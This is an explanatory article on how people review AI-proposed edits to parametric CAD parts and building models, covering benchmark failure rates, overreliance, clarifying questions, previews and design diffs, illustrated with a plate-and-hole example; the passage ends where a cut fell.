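# Human review of AI-proposed edits to physical designs: trust, correction speed and what user studies show

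## AI-proposed edits to physical designs and what a reviewer must decide

Engineers and architects mostly use computer-aided design (CAD) software to change existing designs. Even a design started from scratch goes through many rounds of changes, as McCarthy and Perrett (2026) point out in a summary of their work at Autodesk Research, the research arm of a large CAD company. AI systems can now make such changes when a user types or says what should be different. An AI-proposed edit is a change that an AI system makes or suggests to an existing design model, and that a person then has to decide whether to accept, reject or correct.

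A design file holds a good deal of information that no picture shows, and AI edits often get that information wrong. A reviewer therefore can't judge an edit only by looking at the design on screen.

### What a design file stores

A parametric model stores a part as dimensions, constraints (rules such as "these two lines stay parallel") and an ordered list of operations, which CAD programs call a feature history or feature tree. For a flat plate with a hole, the steps might be to sketch a rectangle, pull it up into a solid, sketch a circle on the top face and cut the circle through. Later steps depend on earlier ones. The circle lies on a face created by the second step, and a dimension sets the distance from its centre to one side of the rectangle. When someone makes the rectangle longer, the program reruns the steps and places the hole according to that dimension. *Parametric CAD Bench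 v3* (Chen, Xia and Mao, 2026) describes this process more formally, as constraint solvers and dependency graphs that carry a change in an upstream parameter to the geometry downstream.

Someone has to create those ties, and two files can look identical while their ties differ. Suppose a plate is 100 mm long and the centre of its hole is 12 mm from the left side. The designer could have specified that position as 12 mm from the left or 88 mm from the right. If the plate is then stretched to 120 mm, the hole stays 12 mm from the left in the first case but ends up 32 mm from the left in the second. Some AI systems create such ties deliberately. *A Design-Intent-Preserving Agent Harness for Parametric CAD Modeling* (2026) describes one that anchors new sketches to geometry already in the part, so that later changes of dimension carry through to the sketches.

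A building information model (BIM) stores a building as typed objects and the relationships between them, usually for exchange in an open format called Industry Foundation Classes (IFC). A wall in an IFC file is an object of the class "wall", with a shape, a position, properties such as its material, and links to other objects. The wall hosts an opening, which is a separate object, and the door fills that opening. The rooms on either side are also objects, with boundaries that refer to the wall. Moving the wall may therefore mean moving the opening and the door and redrawing the edges of two rooms. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning to Edit IFC Building Models* that IFC allows an opening to remain without its door, so deleting the door raises the question of whether the opening should stay.

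### One plate, one hole, one sentence

For example, a designer is editing a plate 100 mm long, 60 mm wide and 8 mm thick, with a single 10 mm hole through it. The centre of the hole is 12 mm from one short edge and midway between the long edges. A bracket sits underneath, and one bolt passes through both parts. The designer types "move the hole closer to the edge".

The sentence leaves most of the edit open, although a colleague at the next desk would probably just make it or ask one question first. The plate has only one hole, but the bracket also has one, and most real plates have several. "The edge" is probably the short edge, 12 mm from the hole's center, unless the designer was looking at one of the long edges, 30 mm away. The wall of the hole is 7 mm from the short edge (12 mm less the 5 mm radius), so any move of less than 7 mm fits the wording without breaking through the side. The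 sentence also doesn't specify whether the hole in the bracket should move too.

Suppose the AI moves the hole 5 mm towards the near short edge. The centre is now 7 mm from the edge, with 2 mm of material left beside the hole. The edit is wrong if the designer wanted a 2 mm nudge, or if the bolt carries a load that 2 mm of metal cannot hold, even though it looks tidy on screen. If the bracket was not changed to match, the bolt no longer goes in.

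Simple automatic checks would not help much here, because the altered plate has the same volume as before and passes all three ease-of-manufacture screens in *CADEngBench* (Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, 2026). Those screens require walls of at least 1 mm, holes at least 2 mm wide and holes no deeper than eight times their diameter. Singh and colleagues present them as general screens and do not claim that they certify a part for manufacture.

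What would count as a right edit, then? The most usable answer comes from Zhang and colleagues, who test edits to buildings with four checks:

- validity: the file still loads, and the edit has introduced no new errors;
- intent: the requested change happened;
- dependency: whatever had to follow the change did follow;
- preservation: nothing else changed.

The plate passes the validity check. It passes the intent check if the designer meant 5 mm towards that edge, and it fails the dependency check if the bracket should have moved too. An edit can pass all four checks and still cause problems later. If the AI replaced the 12 mm dimension with fixed coordinates for the hole, nobody will notice until somebody resizes the plate.

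### Right or wrong, accepted or rejected

The reviewer's decision has two outcomes and so does the truth about the edit, which gives four cases.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Edit is right** | A good change goes in | A good change is lost (underreliance) |
| **Edit is wrong** | An escaped error stays in the design (overreliance) | The reviewer catches the error |

Overreliance is the share of wrong edits that the reviewer accepts. Underreliance is the share of right edits that the reviewer rejects. If 70 of 100 edits are right and a reviewer accepts 63 of those and 12 of the 30 wrong ones, underreliance is 7 out of 70, or 10%, and overreliance is 12 out of 30, or 40%. The reviewer still makes 81 correct decisions out of 100, so overall accuracy can be high even when overreliance is too. A reviewer who accepts every edit has 0% underreliance and 100% overreliance.

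Both figures describe reliance, meaning what a person does with the AI's output. Trust is the person's belief that the AI will perform well, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. A reviewer may report deep distrust of the software and still accept its edits because a deadline is close. Trust calibration is how closely trust and reliance follow whether the AI is actually right. A well-calibrated reviewer accepts correct edits and stops the others, while a reviewer whose trust stays fixed, whether high or low, can be calibrated only by chance.

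Only one of the benchmarks discussed below has enough data to fill in the table for design edits, and the data come from a single person. Zhang and colleagues showed a practitioner 30 AI edits to building models, half of which had failed the four checks, as before-and-after views with the changed elements highlighted. The practitioner accepted 1 of 11 wrong edits and rejected 1 of 10 right ones, which gives respectable rates of 9% for overreliance and 10% for underreliance. But the practitioner could not judge the other nine edits from the views, and working software rarely offers a "cannot tell" option.

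### How often the edits fail, and how

Otherwise, the benchmarks measure how many wrong edits the AI sends to a reviewer, but not how many the reviewer misses. Programs did most of the grading.

The most discouraging recent figures come from a November 2026 paper by Chen and colleagues at the company gNucleus AI. They gave 13 AI systems 30 tasks in FreeCAD, an open-source CAD program. In each task, the system built a part from a text description and then produced an edited version. One task starts with a flanged pipe housing. The edit adds a front plate with four bolt holes and cuts four openings into the rear flange, but must leave the tubular body and its 50.8 mm bore unchanged. A program scored both versions of each part against reference models, for shape and for the named dimensions.

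On the create-and-edit tasks, the best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra working through the Codex coding agent, averaged 44.37%. Claude Opus 5.5, working through Claude Code, had the highest score on the benchmark as a whole and reached 84.66% at rebuilding parts from engineering drawings, but only 39.69% on create-and-edit tasks. Of 390 attempts at these tasks, 162 scored zero. All 13 systems scored zero on five tasks in the benchmark, all of which were create-and-edit tasks. Crashes explain few of the zeros. Across all 100 tasks in the benchmark, 393 attempts scored zero, and in 359 of those the system submitted a model that failed on shape, dimensions or both.

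These numbers need some discounting because the scoring is severe. Ten missed dimensions reduce a file's score to zero, and a sensible part built in an unusual way can lose points. More important for a reviewer, the AI had to build its own starting part, so a poor start lowered the score for the edit. Results look better when the AI starts from a sound file. In August 2026, Singh and colleagues supplied 300 existing parts with one instruction each and allowed a single attempt. An edit passed only if the requested change measured correctly and every listed feature elsewhere was intact. The eight models they tested, all older than Astra, still got roughly three or four edits in every ten wrong. Pass rates ranged from 59% (GLM-4.6V) to 72% (Gemini 3 Flash), with GPT-5.2 at 70% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 67%.

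AI-built parts can be unreliable to edit. In October, Zou, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*, tested GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting. They gave it 11 mechanical parts and assemblies as bare shapes with no modeling history and had it rebuild each as a parametric model. All 11 rebuilt models had sketches, operations and dimensions, but five contained invalid solids. The researchers set those aside and changed ten dimensions by hand, one at a time, on each of the other six, and 52 of the 60 changes worked.

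All eight failures came from two housings that looked nearly perfect, with surfaces on average within 0.06 mm of the originals. When the researchers shrank the main flange of one housing from 146 to 73 mm, the mounting holes stayed in place, which left them outside the flange, and they disappeared. On the other housing, deepening a side section from 36 to 54 mm closed up a hole. A control rod shaft, the least faithful copy of the six at about 0.5 mm, passed all ten changes. Closeness of shape was therefore not a useful guide to whether a model would still be correct after an edit. People made these changes, so the study does not measure AI edits as such, but it does show that a reviewer who accepts a part on its looks can end up with a model that breaks when someone next changes it.

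In the IFC work of November 2026, Zhang and colleagues measured the same weakness in AI edits themselves. They set 1,990 editing tasks on 13 real building projects and grouped them by how much else had to change as a result. Of the five models they tested without special training, three (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B) solved 76.5% to 85.8% of the tasks that affected a single element. When the task was to move a wall and update the boundaries of the neighbouring rooms, the same three solved 13% to 38%. Kimi K3, by far the strongest of the five, fell from 92.5% to 74%. At least 96% of each model's results passed the validity check. Even Qwen3.5-9B, which completed only 16% of the tasks, produced a valid file 98% of the time, so a valid file is weak evidence that the edit is correct.

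Training seems to fix this weakness. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model solved all the wall-and-room tasks after training on tens of thousands of checked examples and then on its own attempts, with all four checks as the reward. But the training and test tasks came from the same templates, and it is still unknown how well the skill carries over to new types of request.

### What counts as wrong

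Failure rates vary widely with how they are measured. *BIM-Edit* (Nithyanantham, Kujat and colleagues, 2026), published in June, tested seven models on 324 building-editing tasks: the Pro and Mini versions of GPT-5.4, Gemma 4 31B, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Qwen 3.6 Plus. The best average score was 49.5%, and no model fully solved more than 3.4% of the tasks. Gemma 4 31B fully solved 0.9%, but it completed 68% of the tasks in the November study.

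Part of the gap comes from tools, since Zhang and colleagues supplied ready-made functions for jobs like moving the end of a wall. The tasks differ too. Much of the gap probably comes from different definitions of success. Nithyanantham and colleagues compared each result with one hand-made target file and required a match of at least 98% on shape, on object types and properties, and on relationships. Some edits a designer would accept will fail that test. The November checks accept any result that obeys the task's rules, including some edits that leave unlisted dependents in a mess. A reviewer's standard will lie somewhere between the two.

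The June scores do match the later work on where models have trouble. All seven models scored higher on geometry than on object types or relationships. For example, a door can be in the right place but not connected to its wall. Gemini 3.0 Flash, the leader, averaged 69 for geometry, 42 for types and properties, and 38 for relationships.

AI edits to mechanical parts fail in similar ways. *ReliCAD* (September 2026), a paper on a rival system, reports that the earlier CAD-Editor could handle simple requests but often left changes incomplete, lost existing features or produced disconnected pieces when a request involved exact dimensions or complicated structure. The paper is not the most neutral source, since it compares a competitor with its own system, but its findings match what others found.

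Only one of these benchmarks used a panel of designers to judge what was acceptable. For neuralCAD-Edit, published in April 2026, ten experts with 8 to 13 years in mechanical design made 192 requests for edits to existing models, as if asking a colleague. For each model they made an easy, a medium and a hard request, which they expected to take a professional 2, 5 and 10 minutes. They typed some of the requests. For the rest they talked while turning the model on screen and pointing at it, and for half of all requests they could also draw on it. The expert who made the request and a second expert who had seen only the request then each made the edit, producing 384 human edits in 28.4 hours, or about four and a half minutes each.

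Perrett, Bouchard and McCarthy (2026), in *neuralCAD-Edit*, then had five experts rate every edit for how well it followed the request and for the quality of the work. Edits by the second human expert were acceptable on both counts 78% of the time, compared with 25% for GPT 5.2, 10% for Gemini 3 Pro and 5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These AI models date from late 2025, and the rates have surely risen since, but the kinds of error will probably change less. GPT 5.2 produced a valid CAD model 99% of the time, so most of its rejected edits were valid files containing the wrong design. Errors across the AI models included propellers on the wrong corners of a drone and new spokes that didn't touch the part they were meant to support.

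Raters accepted only 82% of the edits that requesters made themselves, even though the requesters knew what they wanted. The rubric was strict, and the raters may have read some requests differently from the requesters. If experienced designers disagree about nearly one in five human edits, some of what a study counts as overreliance or underreliance will be disagreement about the request.

Having another AI judge the edits does not solve this problem, at least with models of that generation. Gemini 3 Pro accepted 93% of the GPT 5.2 edits, whereas the experts had accepted a quarter of them.

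### Requests for a dimension and requests for a function

The wording of a designer's request affects both how often the edit fails and how it fails. Sun and Sha (2026) tested this in June in *LLM4CAD-Editor*, using a version of the Qwen3-32B language model that they had trained for CAD editing. They described changes at three levels. A parameter request gives the numbers, such as replacing a rounded edge of radius 0.05 with a bevel of 0.05. An operation request names the step and may leave out the numbers. A function request gives the purpose, such as a bevelled finish "for easier assembly".

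They compared each result with a target model using overlap and edit distance. Overlap is the volume the two solids share, divided by the volume they cover together. Edit distance is the number of operations someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn the AI's sequence into the target sequence.

| Request states | Overlap with target | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.935 | 0.176 |
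| Operations | 0.871 | 0.579 |
| Function | 0.708 | 2.859 |

Overlap changes little when a small feature is wrong. A 100 × 60 × 8 mm plate with its 10 mm hole in entirely the wrong place would still overlap the right plate by about 97%. Edit distance is more informative. After a parameter request, the operations in the file were usually the intended ones, and any error was likely to be small and local. After a function request, the file differed from the target by almost three operations on average.

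That does not necessarily make the function edits wrong. As Sun and Sha note, several designs can serve the same purpose, and a comparison with one target marks down all the others. So they had a vision model compare pictures of the part before and after each edit, and it gave 82% of the function edits full marks. That figure should not carry much weight, given how leniently Gemini 3 Pro graded GPT 5.2, and a pair of pictures cannot show a broken dependency. An AI also wrote the requests by working backwards from random changes to existing parts, so even the "function" requests tend to hint at the operation. A request from a designer that just says "make this part stronger" is probably harder to meet.

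One example shows how a request can sound exact but omit a necessary detail. The instruction was to form a conical top on a block by revolving a triangle around the central vertical axis. The AI centred the cone over the block but left it floating in the air, because the instruction didn't specify where to place the triangle.

For the plate, "set the hole 7 mm from the left edge" gives the reviewer a number and a short list of dependent features to check. With "make room for a cable beside the bolt", the reviewer has neither, because the AI could move the hole, shrink it or cut a notch in the side of the plate, and each edit could be modelled without error. Before measuring anything, the reviewer has to work out which purpose the AI was serving and whether the designer would have done it that way.

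## Checking what the AI understood: candidate interpretations and clarifying questions

When a designer types "make room for a cable beside the bolt", the AI can cut a notch in the plate and leave the designer to work out afterwards how it interpreted the request. It can also check before changing the file, either by asking a clarifying question or by showing several candidate interpretations for the designer to choose from.

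Few studies of design editing have measured the effect of checking the AI's interpretation first. The main evidence is one controlled study of shape editing in virtual reality, plus an informal study with a handful of experienced CAD users. The other controlled studies come from programming and data extraction. They are still useful because people there face a similar problem. A short request fits several programs, and the wrong program can look fine.

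### From a vague request to a list of options

A system first has to detect that a request is ambiguous, for example by checking for missing information. *Clarify Before You Draw* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes ProCAD, which makes new CAD parts from text. One language model checks the request for missing or conflicting dimensions, such as two different radii for the same hole. If it finds no problems, it passes the text to a second model that generates the part. Otherwise it sends the user all its questions in one message and rewrites the request to include the answers.

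*DesignAgent3D* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for the look of furniture in scanned rooms. The system fills in a form with the object to change, its new material and style, and anything to avoid. A request like "Make the dining area more modern" leaves most of the form blank, since it could mean the chairs, the table, the lights or the walls. The system asks about the gaps, then shows the user a written plan to confirm before it edits.

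A check for missing information only works for the items somebody thought to list. In the plate example, a check like ProCAD's would probably catch that "closer" has no number, but it would probably miss that the hole in the bracket underneath may need to move as well.

The alternative is to produce many possible results and see where they disagree. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents Socrates, a tool that does this for small programs that edit images or rearrange tables. It starts with dozens or hundreds of candidate programs that fit a couple of examples from the user, and looks for a situation in which they would behave differently. It then groups the programs by what they would do there and merges the groups until at most four remain. A language model describes what each group would do as an answer to a multiple-choice question.

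Socrates favours simple questions whose least helpful answer still eliminates many candidates. Barnaby and colleagues call that share the disambiguation power of a question:

disambiguation power = 1 − (candidates in the largest group ÷ all candidates)

Suppose an AI generates 20 possible edits for "move the hole closer to the edge". Seventeen move it towards the short edge and three towards a long one. Eight also move the hole in the bracket, and 12 don't. Each question can be scored by the smallest share of candidates its answer could rule out. Asking which edge the designer meant could leave 17 candidates, so that question scores 1 − 17/20, or 15%. Asking about the bracket leaves at most 12, so it scores 40%, and the system should ask it first.

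The formula counts candidates but doesn't account for how much damage each misreading would do. A reading that appears in only one of 20 candidates may still be worth asking about if following it would mean scrapping the part. Comparing candidates also can't expose a wrong assumption that the AI makes in all of them.

The designer then needs to be able to judge the options. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) describes a model that responds to an ambiguous question with up to five interpretations, each with its own answer. Stating the interpretation helped especially when the answer was a database query, which is hard to understand by itself. A changed constraint in a CAD sketch is not much easier to read, so a picture of the edit probably needs a line of text beside it, such as "moves the hole 5 mm, leaves the bracket alone".

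### A controlled test on 3D shapes

Chen, Gomaa and colleagues (2026) (not the Chen team behind the FreeCAD benchmark) compared clarifying questions with previews. They built DisambVR, a virtual-reality program in which the user edits a shape by talking to GPT-4o, an old OpenAI model. Each of the 24 participants tried to make a white shape match a green target shown next to it.

The shapes were two kinds of doughnut and a rounded block, each defined by four numbers. Nobody told the participants what the numbers were or were called, so a request like "make it bigger" was bound to be ambiguous. For a doughnut, it could mean a wider ring or a fatter tube.

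Every participant used three versions of the program:

- No help: GPT-4o made its best guess at every command.
- Questions: when GPT-4o judged a command to be very ambiguous, it asked something like "Do you mean the major radius or the minor radius?"
- Questions and previews: a few options appeared under the question, each with a small picture and a short description. Pointing at an option laid the resulting shape over the original in purple, and a double-click applied it. Users could also ignore the options and say something else.

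In each version, participants had a short practice and then two trials of up to four minutes. The type of shape changed between versions, and the researchers varied the order across participants.

To score a shape, they took the gap between each parameter and its target, divided it by the parameter's full range, and subtracted the average of the four results from one:

closeness = 1 − ¼ × (sum over the four parameters of |current − target| ÷ (maximum − minimum))

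For example, the ring radius of the faceted doughnut can run from 0.1 to 0.5 and its number of segments from 3 to 10. If the radius is 0.3 but should be 0.4, its gap is the difference of 0.1 divided by the range of 0.4, or 0.25. If the ring has 5 segments but should have 8, that gap is 3 ÷ 7 = 0.43. If the other two parameters are right, closeness is 1 − (0.25 + 0.43 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.83.

| Average | No help | Questions | Questions and previews |
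|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation rounds | 12.3 | 14.3 | 8.23 |
| Minutes per trial | 3.49 | 3.63 | 3.08 |
| Fluctuation in closeness (thousandths) | 5.24 | 3.18 | 2.50 |

The best closeness that people reached did not differ significantly between the versions. Chen and colleagues also ran an equivalence test to check whether any difference was too small to matter, which they defined as less than 0.03. One parameter that is off by 12% of its range lowers closeness by that much. No pair of versions passed, but with 24 people the test had only an 8% to 24% chance of detecting equivalence. They estimate that an adequate test would have needed 56 to 72 participants. It is therefore still unclear whether questions or previews lead to better final shapes.

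The evidence on conversation rounds is much stronger. With questions and previews, people needed a third fewer rounds than with no help and 42% fewer than with questions alone (p < 0.001 for both). Part of this reduction may come from the input method, since users answer a text question by speaking again but accept a preview with a double-click. People with questions and previews also finished each trial about 25 seconds faster than those with no help, but Chen and colleagues treat the times in all three conditions as roughly equal. Questions alone seemed to do worse than no help, averaging two more rounds, although that difference was not significant.

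Questions did make progress steadier. The last row of the table gives the mean squared change in closeness to the target from one edit to the next, which is high when people make large moves towards the target and away again. Questions reduced it significantly, and previews did not reduce it significantly further. Participants reported about the same workload in all three versions.

Fifteen participants found the previews more helpful, six preferred the questions, and three rated them equally. Several complaints about the questions concerned vocabulary. Someone who has never heard of a major radius will struggle to answer a question about it, but the purple overlay shows which part will grow. One participant reported sometimes giving vague instructions on purpose, trusting the system to steer towards the right edit. Though harmless in a matching game, this habit is more worrying when the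 part has to carry a load.

These findings may not fully carry over to a designer working on a real part. Participants could see the target throughout and only had to recognise it, while a designer has to keep the target in mind and may not have decided every detail of it. Only nine of the 24 participants described themselves as experienced with 3D software, which included video games as well as CAD. Nothing else depended on the shapes, so a preview showed everything that mattered, but it would not do so for a plate with a bracket bolted underneath.

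The study also did not measure trust calibration, so it is unclear whether previews help people reject wrong edits or only accept edits faster. Previews always appeared with questions, so the previews alone may have produced the gain. A newer model would presumably misread fewer commands and word its questions better, which could shrink the differences between the versions.

### What programmers do with questions and tests

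Programming by example is a close parallel. The user highlights a few pieces of text to extract from a file, and the system writes a program to extract the rest. A huge number of programs can match those highlights but extract different text from the rest of the file.

In 2015, Mayer, Soares and colleagues, in *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example*, gave 29 people three such jobs. Each person did one job with a plain interface and the other two with extra help. One kind of help was a browser that displayed the program in plain English and let users swap any piece of it for one of five alternatives. The other was a series of questions. The system found a place where two candidate programs gave different results and asked whether to highlight this piece, that piece or nothing there.

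People made fewer errors with the questions than with the plain interface (p = 0.01). They also made fewer with the browser (p = 0.06, which Mayer and colleagues count as significant, though most researchers would not). Neither kind of help made a significant difference to the time. When the questions were available, 93% of people answered them, but only 45% opened the browser when they had it. If a CAD program keeps its alternative readings in a side panel, many designers will probably never look there. The 29 people who finished the study may have been unusually patient, since more than 50 others gave up before the end.

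TiCoder, a system for AI-written code, instead asks the user whether a test is correct. A test states what the program should return for a given input. *Intent Formalization* (2026) gives the example of a request to find the elements that two lists share. If the user rejects one test whose expected output contains duplicates, the system drops every candidate program that keeps them.

In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024), 15 programmers looked for the only correct program among five suggestions. Without help, they succeeded 40% of the time. They succeeded 84% of the time when they first marked two proposed tests as right or wrong and the system removed the programs that contradicted their answers. When they had to type the expected output themselves instead, they succeeded 64% of the time, which was not significantly better than without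 help. Time and confidence did not differ significantly, but people reported less mental effort with either kind of test. Part of the gain probably came from having less to read, since the tests cut the list to three or four programs.

One task shows why confirming was easier than typing. The program had to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0, and the test used the list 1, 2, 4, 6. Everyone who saw the proposed answer, 0, agreed with it. Of those who had to supply the answer, half typed 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have agreed if the AI had proposed 3. But in another task the proposed answers were wrong, and everyone who saw them noticed.

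Socrates produced a similar gap. Eighteen computer science students answered 88.5% of its multiple-choice questions correctly, against 64.1% when they had to supply the output for an example, and they took about as long either way. Even with multiple choice, mistakes accumulate when a system asks several questions in a row. The table-editing tasks needed 4.4 questions on average, and the students got 93.8% of those right. If their errors were independent, they would answer every question in a task correctly only about three times in four. Barnaby and colleagues report that Socrates found the right program in all 157 benchmark tasks, but those tests used a simulated user who answered every question perfectly.

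People seem to judge a concrete proposal more reliably than they can specify a result from scratch, and that probably holds for designers too. Their answers are less precise for a design than for a program, though. A program either passes a test or fails it, but a picture of the edited plate doesn't show which side the hole is positioned from. A question in the style of Socrates could settle that, such as "If the plate later becomes 20 mm longer, should the hole stay 12 mm from the left side or 88 mm from the right?" None of these studies tested such questions with designers, though it would be easy to do.

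### When to ask

A system that asked about every request would soon annoy its users. A sensible rule is to ask when the chance of a misreading, multiplied by the harm from the wrong edit, exceeds the inconvenience of the question. If a question takes 10 seconds to answer and a wrong edit takes a minute to spot and undo, asking saves time on average when the chance of a misreading is above one in six. If the wrong edit could reach the workshop, almost any doubt justifies asking.

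Qi (2026), in *From XR Sketches to CAD*, proposes that the AI should act, ask or put off the change depending on how uncertain it is and how much harm a wrong guess would do. The proposal is conceptual, with no experiment to support it. Its example is a rough 3D sketch of a chair that an AI must turn into a CAD model. The wobbly front rail and the one short leg are drawing errors, but the curved armrests are deliberate. An AI that corrected every irregularity would fix the errors but ruin the armrests. The AI can't identify errors by size alone, because a small deviation may be intended and a large one may be a slip.

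Qi also hypothesizes that asking before an ambiguous change reduces total effort, counting time spent on both answers and corrections. The DisambVR results suggest some caution about this, at least for text-only questions, though many designers of these systems seem to take it for granted.

Asking good questions is also harder with real people than with simulated ones. When another language model wrote the vague requests and played the user, ProCAD's question-asking model scored 0.97 out of 1 for asking what it needed to and no more, and 0.93 for resolving the ambiguity. Yuan and colleagues then had people write vague versions of 100 requests and answer the questions, and CAD experts gave the model 0.76 and 0.79 on the same two measures. Claude Sonnet 4.5, in the same role, scored 0.85 for its questions with the simulated user and 0.60 with people.

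An AI judge gave the first set of scores and people gave the second. But the two kinds of judge agreed on more than 96% of a separate sample, so the human wording probably explains most of the drop. The test was still easy, because the people had the exact dimensions in front of them. Yuan and colleagues trained their system assuming that users can correctly answer any clear question, but a designer who is still deciding how thick the plate should be can't answer a question about its thickness.

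### How many options to show

Showing two to four candidate interpretations is probably enough. The most relevant observation comes from CAD research done before language models dominated the field. *Differentiable 3D CAD Programs for Bidirectional Editing* (Cascaval, Shalah and colleagues, 2021) presents a system in which users drag part of a model and the computer works out which parameter changes would produce that drag. Often more than one set of changes would work. For instance, pulling up the heel of a slipper can mean a higher heel, or a higher heel and a thicker sole. The system finds its options by solving the same problem with different priorities, such as moving the rest of the model as little as possible or keeping the volume the same.

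Cascaval and colleagues watched "a few" longtime CAD users think aloud while working on three models for an hour and a half. The users rarely considered more than two options, and usually looked at others only if neither of the first two came close to what they wanted. The evidence is weak because the study was informal, with no comparison group and no counts, but the participants were the right kind of user.

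The other systems have similar limits. Socrates stops at four groups of programs, and the model in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* stops at five interpretations. Neither limit comes from an experiment that varied the number. Programmers in the TiCoder study did badly when given five unfiltered suggestions, but reading five programs takes much more work than glancing at five pictures of a plate.

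It matters more that the options reflect different interpretations of the request. Three previews that move the hole by 4, 5 and 6 mm use three places on the screen for one interpretation, and a single preview with an editable number would be better. The other two places could show an option that also moves the bracket hole and one that moves the hole toward the long edge.

### When the right reading is not on the list

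At some point, all the options shown will be wrong. When this happened to the CAD users in the 2021 study, they compared the wrong results with each other and could see almost at once how to change their own edit. In the slipper example, a user who sees one version with a thicker sole and one without learns that the drag didn't specify whether the sole should get thicker, and can pull on the sole as well. This is a good reason to show options that differ widely, even if some of them are unlikely.

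The system can also use rejections to narrow what it proposes next. In the data-extraction study, choosing "nothing" marked both proposed pieces as things the program must not extract, and the system then tried again. Users could also highlight their own example. The CAD equivalent would be a "none of these" button with a short comment field, after which the AI would stop proposing the rejected edits.

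The risk is that people will settle for the closest option even when it is wrong. That would be overreliance at an earlier stage than usual, since the designer would accept a wrong interpretation before there is an edit to inspect. None of these studies set out to measure this risk. Barnaby and colleagues include "None of the above" in their example question, but in their experiments the intended program was always among the candidates. In DisambVR, users could see the target and tell whether an option brought them closer to it.

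A mistaken answer can cause the same trouble. In TiCoder, one wrong verdict on a test removes every correct program, so the user sees only wrong ones from then on. Fakhoury and colleagues conclude that users need to be able to skip a question. A designer who doesn't know yet whether the bracket will change should be able to skip that question, and the system should then keep both possibilities open. The practitioner who checked 30 building edits for Zhang and colleagues could not judge nine of them from the views provided, so "don't know" is likely to be a common answer.

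Sometimes the designer has no particular interpretation in mind. In Qi's chair, the backrest is only a few strokes because its form is undecided, so asking "which of these did you mean?" makes little sense. Qi suggests offering alternatives that fit the rest of the chair, and the designer can adopt one or leave the backrest undecided.

The request may also be impossible. Users of the 2021 system occasionally tried a drag that the model's structure did not allow, and they were usually unsure what had gone wrong. If the designer of the plate asks to move the hole 8 mm towards the short edge, the hole will break through the side, because only 7 mm of metal separates them. More candidate interpretations would not help the designer, who needs to see that only 7 mm is available.

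## Inspecting what changed: previews, design diffs and automatic checks

Once the AI has moved the hole, the reviewer needs to know how the new version of the plate differs from the old one. Programmers can easily see what changed with a diff, which lists the lines of code that an edit added and removed. A CAD part has no such lines, so a design diff has to compare the shape, the stored values or the operations instead.

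A preview gives similar information before the edit is applied. An automatic check tests the new version against one rule, such as a minimum wall thickness.

The studies of these aids in design work are small, each analysing data from 6 to 12 people. None compared how many wrong AI edits people caught with and without a diff or preview. The best measurements come from an experiment on updates to software agents, which did not involve inspecting shapes.

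### Three diffs of one plate

To show everything an edit changed, a geometric diff treats the old and new versions as solids and subtracts each from the other. Subtracting the old version from the new one leaves the material the edit added, and the reverse subtraction leaves the material it removed.

In the plate example, the AI moves a 10 mm hole 5 mm towards the near short edge, through metal 8 mm thick. The old and new positions of the hole overlap, and only the parts outside the overlap change. For two circles of radius r whose centres are a distance d apart:

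overlap = 2r² × arccos(d ÷ 2r) − (d ÷ 2) × √(4r² − d²)

With r and d both 5 mm, the overlap is 52.36 − 21.65 = 30.71 mm². A whole circle covers 78.54 mm², which leaves a crescent of 47.83 mm² on each side. Each crescent has a volume of about 383 mm³ in metal 8 mm thick. The edit removes one crescent on the side nearer the edge and fills in an identical one on the far side.

Suppose an AI edit moves a hole in a metal plate 5 mm closer to the edge. The edit removes as much metal as it adds, so a mass check shows no change. A geometric diff is more useful because it shows two coloured crescents, each 5 mm across at its widest. But it doesn't highlight the main danger, which is that the metal between the hole and the edge has shrunk from 7 mm to 2 mm. The remaining 2 mm are solid in both versions, so the diff leaves them uncoloured.

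A parametric diff lists the stored values that changed. Here it has one line, "distance from left side: 12 mm → 7 mm", which is exact and shorter than a picture. The reviewer still has to subtract the 5 mm radius to find that 2 mm of material remains between the hole and the side. If the designer had dimensioned the hole from the right, the line would read "88 mm → 93 mm", and the reviewer would also need the length of the plate. A parametric diff can also make a large change look small. Stretching the plate from 100 to 120 mm changes a single value but may move the hole 20 mm further from the left side.

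A structural diff compares the operations and the links between them. It shows which operations the edit added, deleted, replaced or reordered, and which later operations depend on them. If the AI only changed 12 to 7, this diff is empty because the operations and links are intact. If the AI instead deleted the hole and cut a new one at fixed coordinates, the new plate has the same shape, but the structural diff shows that the hole is no longer linked to the left side.

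Ordinary CAD software can break such ties without warning. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CADModelScope*, built a small part in Autodesk Fusion in which two straight edges fix the position of a hole. When they rounded a corner in an earlier sketch, one of those edges became a curve. Fusion dropped the dimension that relied on it and gave no error, so the hole stopped following later changes to the part. Onshape, a rival program, would report a missing reference. A geometric diff of that edit would probably show only the rounded corner.

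For the moved hole, assuming the AI changed only the 12 mm dimension, the results look like this:

| Diff or check | Result | Does it reveal the 2 mm of metal? |
|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume check | No change | No |
| Geometric diff | 383 mm³ removed, 383 mm³ added | Only if the reviewer measures it |
| Parametric diff | 12 mm → 7 mm | Only after subtracting the radius |
| Structural diff | No change | No |
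| Rule: at least 5 mm between hole and edge | Fails at 2 mm | Yes |

The rule in the last row works because someone set the 5 mm minimum in advance. This plate would pass the general screen mentioned earlier, which only requires walls of at least 1 mm.

If an AI edit moves a bolt hole in a plate but not the matching hole in the bracket underneath, a diff won't show the mistake, because it lists only the changes that were made. Catching the mistake requires a check on the assembly, for instance that the two holes still line up well enough for the bolt to pass.

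### Finding the operation that went wrong

The plate has only four operations. Real parts can have hundreds, and the visible damage may be a long way from its cause.

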